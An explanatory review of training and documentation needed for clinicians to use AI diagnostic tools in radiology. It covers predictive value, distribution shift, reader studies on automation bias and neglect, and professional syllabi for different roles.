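# Clinician training and algorithm documentation as prerequisites for adopting AI diagnostic tools in radiology

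## What do AI imaging tools do, and what do clinicians need to know to use them?

Radiology is the branch of medicine that uses X-rays, computed tomography (CT), magnetic resonance imaging and ultrasound to find and follow disease. A reader interprets each image and writes a report for the doctor who requested it. The reader is usually a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in imaging), sometimes a trainee, and in some services a radiographer (the professional who takes the images). An AI imaging tool is software that uses machine learning to detect, rank, measure or describe findings on medical images. Typical tools look for fractures, lung nodules or bleeding in the brain. In *AI Revolution in Radiology, Radiation Oncology and Nuclear Medicine*, Carriero, Cannella and colleagues (2025) counted 213 AI imaging tools with a CE mark, which certifies that a product meets European health and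 safety rules.

Professional bodies widely hold that before a hospital relies on an AI diagnostic tool, its staff should know how to use and question it, and the hospital should have documents that explain how the maker built the tool, how it performed in tests and where it fails. To judge that view, readers need some idea of what these tools produce and how their output can mislead.

### One chest X-ray, from request to report

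When a patient arrives at an emergency department with a cough and a fever, a doctor may request a chest X-ray, which a radiographer takes. The image joins a worklist, the queue of studies waiting for a radiologist. The radiologist opens it, compares it with any earlier images, dictates a report and signs it. *AI solutions to the radiology workforce shortage* (Jing, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes possible uses for AI at nearly every step, including software to help the doctor choose the right examination and to catch a badly positioned image before it reaches the radiologist. The tools most relevant here act after the image joins the worklist and before the radiologist signs the report.

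A triage tool analyses each image on arrival and moves it up the worklist if it looks urgent. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) includes timings from simulations and a real deployment. In one simulation, AI ordering cut the average reporting delay for critical chest X-ray findings from 11.2 days to 2.7. In another, the average wait for a report on a pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make it collapse) fell from 80.1 minutes to 35.6, although the longest waits could grow unless the department added safeguards. A sick patient whom the tool misses waits behind everyone it flagged. In the real deployment, on CT scans that showed clots in the lung arteries, the reduction was smaller, from 59.9 minutes to 47.6.

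A detection tool may draw a box or coloured patch over a suspicious area before the radiologist opens the image. Carriero and colleagues show a chest X-ray on which a commercial tool marked a faint area of consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) behind the heart, where it is easy to overlook. A CT scan confirmed the finding. This single example does not show how often such marks are correct.

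Other software can measure the diameter of a nodule, retrieve last year's image and calculate how much the nodule has grown. The newest tools are vision–language models, which draft text from an image for the radiologist to edit before signing. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* reports that early systems wrote clinically acceptable drafts under constrained conditions.

What a clinician can conclude from an AI tool's output depends on the tool's task. An X-ray that a triage tool does not move up the queue may still be abnormal, and a tool that checks only for pneumothorax gives no information about tumours. *Teaching AI for Radiology Applications*, a syllabus from four American imaging societies, therefore advises users to learn each tool's intended use, meaning the patients, images, users and task for which a regulator cleared it.

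### From image to score to flag

To build a tool that detects pneumonia, developers collect a large set of images, label each one "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", and run a procedure that searches for a pattern that can reproduce the labels. They do not write rules for what pneumonia looks like. *What the radiologist should know about artificial intelligence* (Neri, de Souza et al., 2019) describes the usual type of model, an artificial neural network. It has thousands to millions of simple units arranged in layers and joined by links, each with a numerical weight. The image enters as a grid of brightness values. Each layer combines the numbers from the layer before it according to the weights, and the last layer produces the answer. During training, the software compares that answer with the label, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats the process over the whole set many times.

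The quality of the labels therefore matters a great deal. Neri and colleagues use the term "ground truth" for the answer that developers assume to be correct. Ideally it comes from a tissue sample or an operation. If it comes only from a radiologist's reading, the model will tend to reproduce that radiologist's mistakes. Developers also may not find enough examples of rare diseases to train on.

A network can also fit its training images too closely, a failure known as overfitting. If most of the pneumonia cases came from one portable machine on an intensive care ward, the network may treat the look of that machine's images as a sign of pneumonia, score well on the training set and do badly elsewhere. Developers guard against this by using larger, more varied data and by testing on images not used in training. External validation is a more demanding version of this test, using data from hospitals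 that supplied none of the training data.

For our patient's X-ray, the finished model might produce a score of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. A higher score means that the image more closely resembles the pneumonia cases, but a score of 0.73 doesn't necessarily mean a 73% chance of pneumonia. Only further checking can establish what probability each score corresponds to. The tool flags images that score above a set threshold, so it would flag this X-ray if the threshold were 0.50. Many tools display the flag without the score, so clinicians would see that an image scoring 0.51 was flagged and one scoring 0.49 was not, but not that the scores were nearly the same.

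Someone has to choose the threshold. Lowering it catches more sick people but also raises more false alarms among healthy people.

### What a flag is worth

Two numbers describe performance at a given threshold. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the tool flags. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it leaves alone. Makers and researchers quote both routinely, but neither answers the question a reader faces with a flagged X-ray on the screen, which is how likely this patient is to have the disease. The answer to that is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that have the disease, and it depends on prevalence, meaning how common the disease is among the people who get the scan:

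positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose two hospitals each scan 10,000 people using a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. One hospital screens people without symptoms, of whom 1% have the disease. The other uses the tool in a specialist clinic, where 20% of patients have it.

| | Screening, prevalence 1% | Specialist clinic, prevalence 20% |
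|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 2,000 |
| Flagged correctly | 90 | 1,800 |
| Patients without the disease | 9,900 | 8,000 |
| Flagged wrongly | 990 | 800 |
| All flagged patients | 1,080 | 2,600 |
| Positive predictive value | about 8% | about 69% |
| Diseased patients among the unflagged | 10 of 8,920 | 200 of 7,400 |

The software, the threshold and the two headline percentages are the same in both columns, but eleven out of twelve flags in the screening programme are false alarms, while about seven in ten flags in the clinic are correct. The last row shows that the absence of a flag is much less reassuring in the clinic, where an unflagged patient has roughly a 1 in 37 chance of having the disease, compared with 1 in 900 in the screening programme. A radiologist who works in both places and interprets the tool's output the same way in each will misjudge it in at least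 one of them.

### When the patients or the scanners change

Sensitivity and specificity may not stay at the 90% assumed in the example when a tool is used in a new setting. Distribution shift, a difference between the data a tool was trained on and the patients or scanners it is now used with, can lower both. It can occur when a hospital serves older patients than those in the training set, buys a scanner that renders lung tissue with a different texture, or changes its imaging protocol. Neri and colleagues warn that a model built on data skewed by age, sex or ethnicity may fit other groups poorly. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* cites a large study of chest X-ray models that missed disease more often in female and Black patients than in others.

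Shift can also occur after a tool has been introduced successfully. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026), a position paper from the UK's professional body for the specialty, lists changes in the local population, changes in imaging equipment and software updates among the reasons performance alters over time. A software update changes the tool rather than the patients, but it creates much the same problem for the clinician reading the images. The clinician may get no warning, because a model given an unfamiliar kind of image will often still return a score that looks like any other.

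### What the reader has to bring

Readers cannot be relied on to overrule a tool whenever it is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement or contrary evidence, can lead a reader to accept a false flag or dismiss a real abnormality that the tool left unmarked. Researchers have measured this effect in reader studies, in which people interpret the same cases under different conditions, such as with and without AI. Readers may also trust a tool too little. A reader who has seen eleven false alarms for every true one may stop looking at the flags.

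The American College of Radiology (2026) approved its first guideline on imaging AI at its annual meeting this year. The *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* calls for users to understand what kind of image a tool needs, what a regulator cleared it for, what form its output takes and how to interpret it. They should also know the tool's limits and how scanner settings, image quality, patient characteristics and disease prevalence affect its results. A course can teach the general knowledge, such as why prevalence matters. Details specific to a product can come only from whoever built or tested it, through documents such as the instructions for use or a model card (a short structured summary of an algorithm's purpose, data, performance and limits). Training and documentation therefore depend on each other, because a radiologist needs both a product's test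 results and enough knowledge of measures such as predictive value to interpret them.

### How many use AI, and how many have had training

The best recent figures on AI use come from the UK, where the heads of all radiology departments answer an annual census. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, published in June 2026, found that 75% of departments used AI. The College's *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR* reports that the share was 69% a year earlier. It adds that in the 2025 census, 58% of departments used AI to help identify features on scans and 11% used it to draft reports.

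These are counts of departments, and a department is counted even if only a few of its radiologists use the tool. Figures for individual radiologists vary widely. Antonopoulos, in the daily bulletin of the Radiological Society of North America, reports that 91% of radiologists in one network of 20 centres had used its AI tools between 2021 and mid-2025. That network had invested in AI, and some of those radiologists may have used the tools only once. A 2024 survey of 232 radiologists in Lombardy, summarised in the review *Conditional Acceptance and the Optimism–Knowledge Gap*, found that 36.2% used AI daily, 38.8% did not, and the rest were uncertain.

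Training lags well behind, though the evidence is less complete. The most recent survey, *R-AI-diographers*, is a UK study of radiographers with 322 participants. Of the 408 answers to its question about AI education, 38% were "none" and 32.8% were "self-taught", so 70.8% indicated no formal instruction. These are shares of answers rather than people, because respondents could tick several boxes. If each "none" came from a different person, nearly half the participants had received no AI education.

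The figures for radiologists are older. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a review published in November 2026, but it relies on surveys from 2019 to 2024. In one survey of 136 radiographers, radiologists and students in 25 countries, 10.3% had received formal AI training. In another, 84.5% of 155 Turkish radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty) had received none. Li and colleagues caution that the surveys differ too much in sampling to compare their percentages directly. However, they all suggest that formal training was uncommon, though courses may have multiplied since.

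### Three meanings of "prerequisite"

Training has plainly not been a prerequisite in the literal sense of something a hospital must have before it can start using AI tools. Three-quarters of UK departments have started, although formal training seems to be the exception in the workforce. The surveys do not establish whether the people who use the tools are the ones who had the training. Those who call training a prerequisite mean that it ought to be one. In SoR's *The AI healthcare ‘revolution’ must be led by expert clinicians* (2026), the Society of Radiographers, the Royal College of Radiologists and the Institute of Physics and Engineering in Medicine jointly argue that safe deployment depends on a trained and properly resourced workforce, and that regulators should require clear communication of a tool's limitations.

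That position can mean several things, and the evidence for each is different.

- **Required by law.** A statute or regulator obliges the hospital to train its staff, or the maker to supply documents. Legal texts settle whether this is so, and the obligation holds even if the training turns out to be useless. Professional guidance is a weaker thing: the American College of Radiology recommends documented training and states that its guideline does not set a legal standard of care.
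- **Needed for safety.** Patients come to more harm without the training or the documents than with them, and no other safeguard makes up the difference. This is an empirical claim. Comparisons of readers with and without training, or with and without the information, can support it or count against it.
- **Sufficient for safety.** Once staff have had the training and the documents are in place, the hospital can use the tool safely. Few people would defend this if asked directly, but a department comes close to assuming it when it files a certificate of attendance and a manual and does nothing more.

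Evidence that clinicians are well trained or that a tool is well documented is not evidence that the tool still performs as expected. A department's radiologists might all understand predictive value and have read the instructions for use carefully. If the department then replaces a scanner, the tool's sensitivity could drop, for example from 90% to 75%. The manual would still describe performance on images from the old scanner, and no individual radiologist would see enough missed cases to notice the change. To detect it, someone would have to compare the tool's output with the final diagnoses every month.

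## How do clinicians go wrong when they read images with AI?

The case for training clinicians to use AI rests largely on reader studies in which researchers recorded how readers responded to a tool that was sometimes wrong. In several of these studies, readers followed bad advice often enough to cause concern. In the largest, radiologists instead made too little use of a tool that was more accurate than most of them.

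### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale from clearly benign to highly suspicious. Each mammogram appeared beside a category that an AI had supposedly suggested. The researchers had simulated the AI so they could decide which suggestions would be wrong. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

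| Radiologists | Number | Accuracy when the suggestion was correct | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in practice, got fewer than half of the wrongly labelled cases right. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that made a mammogram look more suspicious than it was.

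These percentages do not apply directly to a hospital. Three in ten suggestions in the main set were wrong, and a department would probably notice a tool that bad. But frequent errors also give readers more chances to become wary, so they might be more likely to miss the errors of a tool that rarely fails. The study also compared cases with correct suggestions to cases with wrong ones, not reading with AI to reading without it, so radiologists might have misclassified some of those 12 mammograms on their own. A wrong category does not always change a patient's care, since the two most suspicious categories both normally lead to a biopsy.

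### Cancers that the tool missed

A newer experiment, led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and published in *Radiology* in July 2026, compared the same readers with and without a real tool. The radiology news site AuntMinnie gives the main results in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Ten readers interpreted 60 mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool that marked any region scoring at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion. Cameras tracked their gaze. In *Automation bias in action*, a conference abstract that appears to describe the same experiment, Taib, Partridge and colleagues report that the readers worked for the NHS Breast Screening Programme and had a median of 14 years' experience.

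The set included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. The median reader found 71% of them (ten) without the tool and 39% (between five and six) with it.

The tool's false alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 normal mammograms that it had wrongly marked, median specificity rose from 21% unaided to 39% with AI. These were evidently hard cases, since the median reader working alone would have recalled 11 of the 14 healthy women for more tests. On one of these mammograms, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when working alone, but only two did so with AI, even though the tool had placed three marks on the images. The low scores on those marks (35%, 35% and 10%) may have reassured the readers.

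Both changes mean that readers recalled fewer women in the second round. For the missed cancers, that fits automation bias, but the AI reading always came second, and readers who had become less inclined to recall anyone would have produced the same pattern. The gaze data offer some support for automation bias. On the missed cancers, readers fixated slightly less often with AI than without it (0.44 times a second against 0.47) and for slightly less time (0.54 seconds against 0.56). Differences of around 5% seem too small to explain the misses by themselves, so some readers may have looked at a cancer and decided that it was harmless. Chen's team described the work as a pilot study and urged caution in interpreting it.

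Researchers at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands used the same method and got a more favourable overall result. Twelve radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, according to Technology Networks' *AI Support Improves Accuracy in Breast Cancer Screening*. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that the radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI. They also spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast.

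The two studies are compatible, because concentrating on marked areas helps readers find the cancers a tool has marked but makes them more likely to miss cancers elsewhere. Suppose a tool marks 90 of every 100 cancers, and readers' sensitivity on the other ten falls by 32 percentage points, as it did in Nottingham. Readers would miss about three more of those ten, and a rise of about 3.6 points in their sensitivity on the marked 90 would offset the loss. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) notes that AI support raised cancer detection in a large randomised screening trial. The review classes the evidence of harm from experiments like these as a "signal", its term for a finding from a single study or from a design open to confounding.

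### False aneurysms and false reassurance

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) reports that false alarms misled readers. A cerebral aneurysm is a bulge in a brain artery that can burst. Nine readers in Munich examined 20 magnetic resonance scans with and without a commercial detection tool, at least four weeks apart. The tool marked at least one false finding on ten of the scans. Readers had first seen five examples in which the tool was right, and were told to look at its marks before the original images.

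Three of the readers were residents with a year or less of experience in brain imaging. Without AI, they rated an aneurysm as "certainly not present" in 19 of 30 assessments of the falsely marked arteries. With AI, they gave that rating only seven times, and the number of follow-up scans they recommended rose from nine to 21. Three board-certified radiologists changed less, giving that rating 18 times without AI and 14 times with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Three specialist neuroradiologists gave it 19 times both with and without AI.

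Yet the tool also helped the residents more than anyone else. Their sensitivity for real aneurysms rose from 69% to 100%, while the specialists had little room to improve. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how many false alarms a hospital's patients would generate. Kim and colleagues assume that 2% of patients have an aneurysm and that a typical tool has 91.2% sensitivity and 83.5% specificity. With those figures, only about one flag in ten would be correct. (They print a slightly higher figure, 11.3%, which divides the true flags by the false ones instead of by all flags.)

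Two radiologists also told the researchers that they would feel compelled to follow up a flagged finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted that it was an aneurysm. They would then be acting against their own sound judgement. The experiment had three readers at each level and false findings in half the scans, so it cannot establish how often any of this happens in practice. It also did not test what readers do when the tool misses an aneurysm.

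Wrong advice can mislead clinicians even when they have no image to interpret. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 radiology residents received written reports of 15 fictional breast cases. ChatGPT-4 Turbo, a large language model, generated the cases, and two radiologists checked them. Each report came with an "AI estimated malignancy risk" that either suited the case or was deliberately wrong, differing from the suitable estimate by 33 to 80 percentage points. Each resident saw one version of each case, chosen at random.

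Residents in their first three years chose the right management 77.3% of the time with a suitable estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. The most worrying drop was in malignant cases, where their accuracy fell from 92% to 48% when the estimate made a cancer look less dangerous. Residents in their fourth and fifth years were about as accurate with a wrong estimate (89.3%) as with a suitable one (90.7%). They also recognised bad estimates more readily, giving them a median confidence rating of 1 out of 5, while junior residents gave them 3.

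All the senior residents had completed a breast imaging rotation, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of that rotation from the effect of extra years of residency. Both are training in radiology rather than in AI. Because the residents read text, the results apply to decisions about a reported finding, not to spotting it.

### Correct advice that readers ignore

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients, sometimes with an AI tool's estimate of the probability of each finding. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By that standard, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, they moved their own closer, closing about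 18% of the gap on average, but their accuracy did not improve.

That flat average conceals gains and losses. Readers did better when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and worse when it gave a middling probability. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how radiologists combine their own opinion with the AI's:

log(odds with AI) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's output) + *d* × log(odds without AI)

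Odds are the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The likelihood ratio is how much more often the AI produces a given output when the finding is present than when it is absent. For someone who combined two independent pieces of evidence correctly, *b* and *d* would both equal 1. The radiologists' estimated values were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so they gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The researchers call this automation neglect.

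Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a finding at 20% (odds of 1 to 4), and the AI produces an output with a likelihood ratio of 8. If the output is independent of the radiologist's assessment, the odds should rise to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist ends up at about 34%.

Neglect alone would waste some of the AI's value but would not make radiologists less accurate. Agarwal and colleagues trace the harm to a second mistake, treating the AI's opinion as independent of the radiologist's even though both are based on the same X-ray. A radiologist who has already noticed a faint shadow may take an AI score of 40% as further evidence of disease, although the AI may be responding to the same shadow. When the AI's score was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates, whereas a correct calculation would have lowered them.

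These radiologists were trained on the tool with written instructions and a video that explained how its developers built it and how well it performed on different findings. They also saw 50 example X-rays with the AI's output and had to answer comprehension questions correctly before they could start. This would be quite good training for a hospital to offer before introducing a new tool. Because every participant received the training, we can't tell from the experiment whether it helped, but it was not enough to produce an average gain.

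The setting was artificial in some respects. Radiologists entered probabilities with a slider, which few do at work, and the AI gave numbers without marking where on the image a finding was. The specialists' combined opinion, which served as the correct answer, could also be wrong. Still, the main results held when the researchers defined the correct answer in other ways, and paying radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference.

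Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence better, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without AI. In an editorial reported by RSNA (2025), Agarwal's co-author Pranav Rajpurkar and the physician Eric Topol similarly called for a clear separation of roles because radiologists are "stuck between distrust and dependence".

### Does experience predict who benefits?

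The experiments with planted errors suggest that junior readers are most at risk. But in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed data from 140 radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment and found that years in practice, a specialism in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would improve with AI.

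The difference may come partly from what the researchers measured. Dratsch and colleagues isolated the cases with wrong advice, while Yu and colleagues measured the net effect of good and bad advice together. Junior readers could gain more than senior ones from correct advice, lose more from wrong advice, and end up with much the same net benefit. The Munich residents fit that pattern, since they found more real aneurysms but also accepted more false ones. Sample size also matters, because claims about the resilience of very experienced readers rest on five people in one experiment and three in another.

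Radiologists' skill without AI was also a poor predictor of how much they benefited from it. Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of cases and benefit on another. When they deliberately used the same cases for both, they found a strong but spurious link. A radiologist who has an unlucky run on a set of unaided cases looks weak, and will tend to do better on the same cases with AI simply because the bad luck is unlikely to repeat.

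The AI's accuracy on the individual case mattered much more. When its estimate was within 20 points of the specialists' (on a scale of 0 to 100), radiologists' own estimates improved by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, which was rare, theirs got worse by 16.8. Estimates that were too high generally did more harm than estimates that were too low by the same amount. The Nottingham readers showed the reverse, detecting fewer of the cancers that the tool missed and handling its false alarms better than before. It would therefore be unwise to assume that one kind of AI error is always more dangerous.

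Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, returned to all 227 radiologists and examined both skill and calibration, meaning how closely a radiologist's average confidence matched how often they were right. Better-calibrated radiologists gained more from AI than others of similar accuracy, and less accurate radiologists gained more than others with similar calibration. The differences were small, at 0.5 and 0.7 percentage points for each standard deviation, and the link with calibration lost statistical significance in several alternative analyses. That link is only an association, but if better calibration does increase the gains from AI, radiologists may need feedback on their own error rates as well as lessons about the AI.

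Records from routine work don't clarify the role of experience either. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at a large academic health system as they read 117,063 CT scans for clots in the lung arteries. Radiologists rejected 30% of an AI tool's positive flags in their first year with it, and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have become less willing to challenge them; the researchers could not tell which. Some radiologists continued to reject about half of the flags while others accepted nearly all of them, and experience had no clear relationship with how often they agreed with the tool.

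*Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) provides some evidence from pathology that experience reduces reliance on AI. In an online experiment, 28 experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, and those with more experience and more confidence in their own ability depended less on the AI. The chest X-ray results show that relying on AI less does not necessarily mean using it well. Time pressure did not make the experts abandon correct judgements for wrong advice more often, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

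### What training would have to correct

A general warning to be sceptical of AI might help readers reject its false flags, but it could also lead them to ignore more of the correct ones. Training therefore has to address specific mistakes.

To reject a false positive, a reader needs to know what the tool tends to mistake for disease. Of the ten false aneurysms in the Munich experiment, five were loops in an artery, three were infundibula (harmless funnel-shaped widenings where a small artery begins) and two were small branching arteries. A resident who knew this could check for those structures whenever the tool marked an aneurysm. General radiology teaching covers the anatomy, but the tool's documentation would have to list the structures that the tool tends to mistake for aneurysms.

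*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, 2026) uses examples from breast imaging to illustrate two lapses that can lead radiologists to miss disease. In one, a busy radiologist sees that the tool has marked nothing, signs the report without a close look and misses a small tumour. The remedy is to search the whole image regardless of what the tool has marked. In the other, the radiologist notices suspicious edges on a lump, sees that the AI has given it a low score and drops the concern. Conti classes this as anchoring, or holding on to one piece of information despite evidence against it. A more thorough search would not help in this case, because the radiologist has already found the cancer. The radiologist needs a reason to trust the first impression, or at least to ask a colleague before discarding it.

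To avoid neglect and double counting, which are both errors in weighing evidence, readers need to know how much a given score from a given tool should change their minds, and when the score only reflects what they have already seen. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment had performance figures and 50 examples but still made these errors. The experiment did not test a different kind of training, in which readers practise and get feedback on their own combined judgements.

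When radiologists order a scan only because the software flagged something and they fear legal trouble, they have not misread the image, so a course in image interpretation will not change their decision. Kim and colleagues instead call for clear guidelines and legislation that let doctors act on their medical judgement.

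## What should each member of the radiology team be taught?

The mistakes in those experiments all happened while readers were interpreting images, but managers and developers can cause a reader's errors much earlier. A manager may buy a fracture detector for a children's hospital when its maker tested it only on adults. A developer may train the detector on labels that no radiologist has checked. Managers and developers need different knowledge from readers, and a syllabus that four American societies published in October 2025 sets out what each role should learn.

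### Four roles in the American syllabus

*Teaching AI for Radiology Applications*, a syllabus from four professional societies, gives each role its own areas of competence. The societies represent medical physicists (AAPM), radiologists (ACR and RSNA) and specialists in imaging informatics, the computing side of radiology (SIIM). RSNA (2025) reports that nearly 30 experts worked on the syllabus, which three journals published simultaneously.

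| Role | What the person does | Areas of competence |
|---|---|---|
| User | Works with an AI imaging tool in patient care | Properties of algorithms; effective use; limitations; safe use; giving feedback |
| Purchaser | Chooses a tool and answers for it once it is running | Assessing the product and vendor; fit with the site; testing before use; monitoring afterwards; value |
| Clinical collaborator | Gives a development team medical advice | Defining the task; assembling the data; evaluating the model; trying out early versions |
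| Developer | Builds the algorithm | Identifying a problem worth solving; understanding medical data; evaluating the model and its usefulness; deployment; regulation |

For users, the societies stress that algorithms fail in ways people do not. A radiologist who misses a fracture has often overlooked something faint, whereas a network might miss an obvious fracture because the image came from an unfamiliar scanner. Users should have a named person to alert if performance suddenly drops. *Multisociety Syllabus Defines AI Competencies in Radiology*, a summary on a trade site, lists more detailed competencies, including knowing which patients and images a tool excludes, recognising recurring errors, and interpreting the output alongside the patient's history.

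Purchasers have to count the cost of IT support, upgrades and monitoring as well as the licence, and compare the people in the maker's tests with their own patients. The trade summary also lists local testing and "shadow" deployment, in which the tool runs in the background and readers cannot see its output. The hospital can then compare the tool's output with its readers' reports before anyone relies on it. The summary includes user training among the purchaser's duties, so buyers should budget for it.

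A clinical collaborator can find the cause of errors that look random to an engineer. Suppose a fracture detector raises 40 false alarms in testing. A radiologist might notice that 25 of them mark growth plates, the bands of cartilage near the ends of children's bones, which can look like cracks on an X-ray. The radiologist can also tell the team how often experts disagree about hairline fractures, which helps the team judge how far to trust the labels.

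The developer's list is for someone who can already build a model. It covers what an engineer new to medicine may not know, such as how a radiology department works, what information medical image files contain besides the image, and what privacy law and regulators require.

In a small department, one radiologist may choose an AI fracture detector, oversee it and use it every day. *Teaching AI for Radiology Applications* recommends that people with several roles show competence in all of them.

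The societies describe their work as a syllabus, not a curriculum. It lists what people should know but doesn't prescribe how to teach it, because people may learn the same material better in different ways. This makes the list easy to adapt, but two hospitals could follow it and end up with staff of very different ability. The medical physicist Maryellen Giger, quoted by RSNA, calls the syllabus "a crucial checklist". A checklist can confirm that a course covered automation bias, but someone has to test radiologists to find out whether they can resist it.

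### What UK training asks for

UK radiologists usually train in the specialty for five years. *Radiology AI training and assessment* (Agarwal, Maroo and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the one that ran the chest X-ray experiment) reports that the national curriculum has included AI since 2021. Trainees should be able to appraise AI tools critically and understand how training data limit these tools. They should also know how developers prepare and anonymise data, and understand the basics of radiomics, which extracts numerical measurements from images. The American syllabus covers data preparation mainly for collaborators and developers.

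The AI content in the UK curriculum is a training requirement, but no postgraduate exam or appraisal tests it. Agarwal, Maroo and colleagues point out that busy trainees can easily neglect it, and that supervisors who are still learning about AI may feel unable to judge a trainee's competence. Yet in one survey they cite, 98.7% of UK radiology trainees thought their training should include AI.

They suggest adding AI to assessments that trainees already take:

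- The first part of the Fellowship exam, which covers anatomy and physics, could ask candidates to match AI terms with their definitions.
- The multiple-choice paper that follows could include questions on appraising AI.
- In the final part, candidates now write reports on 25 plain X-rays. Examiners could show AI output with the images and make some of it wrong.
- The yearly review of each trainee's progress could require AI training or an audit of an AI tool.

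They would probably keep AI out of the local test that trainees take before working on call, so that trainees first show they can read images unaided.

These ideas come from trainees and fellows with a keen interest in AI and are not College policy. Matching terms with definitions tests vocabulary, and the reader studies give no indication that poor vocabulary caused readers' mistakes. Reporting X-rays beside a sometimes faulty tool comes much closer to testing the skill that matters. But if the tool were wrong in every difficult case, candidates could pass by ignoring it. A fair exam would also need cases in which the tool is right and most candidates, working alone, would be wrong.

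*Use of artificial intelligence in education and training of radiology*, a review from September 2026, describes a shift from raising awareness of AI to teaching people when to accept, question, verify or reject its output. The review found few objective assessments of whether people can do this.

### Radiographers and sonographers

AI is a core competency for UK radiographers and part of their fitness to practise (Walsh, Stogiannos and colleagues, 2023, *Responsible AI practice and AI education are central to AI implementation*). What each radiographer needs to know depends on their job. Radiographers who take X-rays control what the software receives, and a rotated wrist or a missing side view may give it input unlike any in the maker's tests. Reporting radiographers, who interpret images and sign reports, face the same decisions as radiologists. The Royal College of Radiologists' October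 2026 guidance on fitting AI into reporting systems is for radiologists, reporting radiographers and sonographers, according to a notice from an NHS library (TRFT Library and Knowledge Service, 2026, *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*).

Sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans, choose the view, take the measurements and in some countries write the report. Elnaeem (2026), in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, describes four tasks that AI adds to their work: verifying the tool's measurements against the live image, using it only for its intended purpose, recording how it contributed to the examination, and taking part in audits. To verify an automated measurement of a fetus, for instance, the sonographer checks that the software has chosen the right plane, placed its markers on the right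 structures and produced a plausible number. If the placement looks doubtful, the sonographer measures again by hand.

One study in the review shows why this training must be specific. Eight nurses with no ultrasound experience scanned the hearts of 240 adults, guided by software. Experts judged 98.8% of the scans adequate for assessing the size of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, but 57.5% adequate for assessing the size of the inferior vena cava, the large vein that returns blood from the lower body. A sonographer who knew only the result for the left ventricle would trust the software too much when assessing the vena cava. Elnaeem selected the review's studies alone, and some of the recommendations rest on professional judgement or on evidence from other kinds of imaging, so they are better treated as a reasonable starting point than as a tested programme.

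### How much machine-learning theory does a user need?

Course designers disagree about how much time to spend on how the algorithms work. Schuur, Rezazade Mehrizi and Ranschaert (2021), in *Training opportunities of artificial intelligence (AI) in radiology*, found that most programmes taught the basics of AI to a passive audience. They argued that these basics are "not enough" for radiologists who will use AI tools rather than develop them. Such radiologists need practice on real tools, with teachers from law, ethics and psychology as well as medicine and engineering.

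Others put more emphasis on theory. In Imaging Technology News' *RSNA Launches New AI Certificate Course Emergency Imaging*, a radiologist involved in the course calls understanding the mechanics of AI models "key to harnessing AI's full potential". *A framework to integrate artificial intelligence training into radiology residency programs* gives a more practical reason. Radiologists have traditionally helped decide which equipment a hospital buys, and they can't assess an AI product without a basic understanding of AI.

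Theory can also help with problems the documentation doesn't cover, since no manual can list every way a tool might fail. A reader who knows that a network reproduces patterns in its training images has reason to suspect the tool may make mistakes when the emergency department starts using a new kind of splint, even if nobody has reported a problem. But someone still has to test the tool on patients wearing the splint, because even its developers cannot predict from the network's design which images it will get wrong.

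Nor did learning how the developers had built the tool stop radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment from misjudging its evidence.

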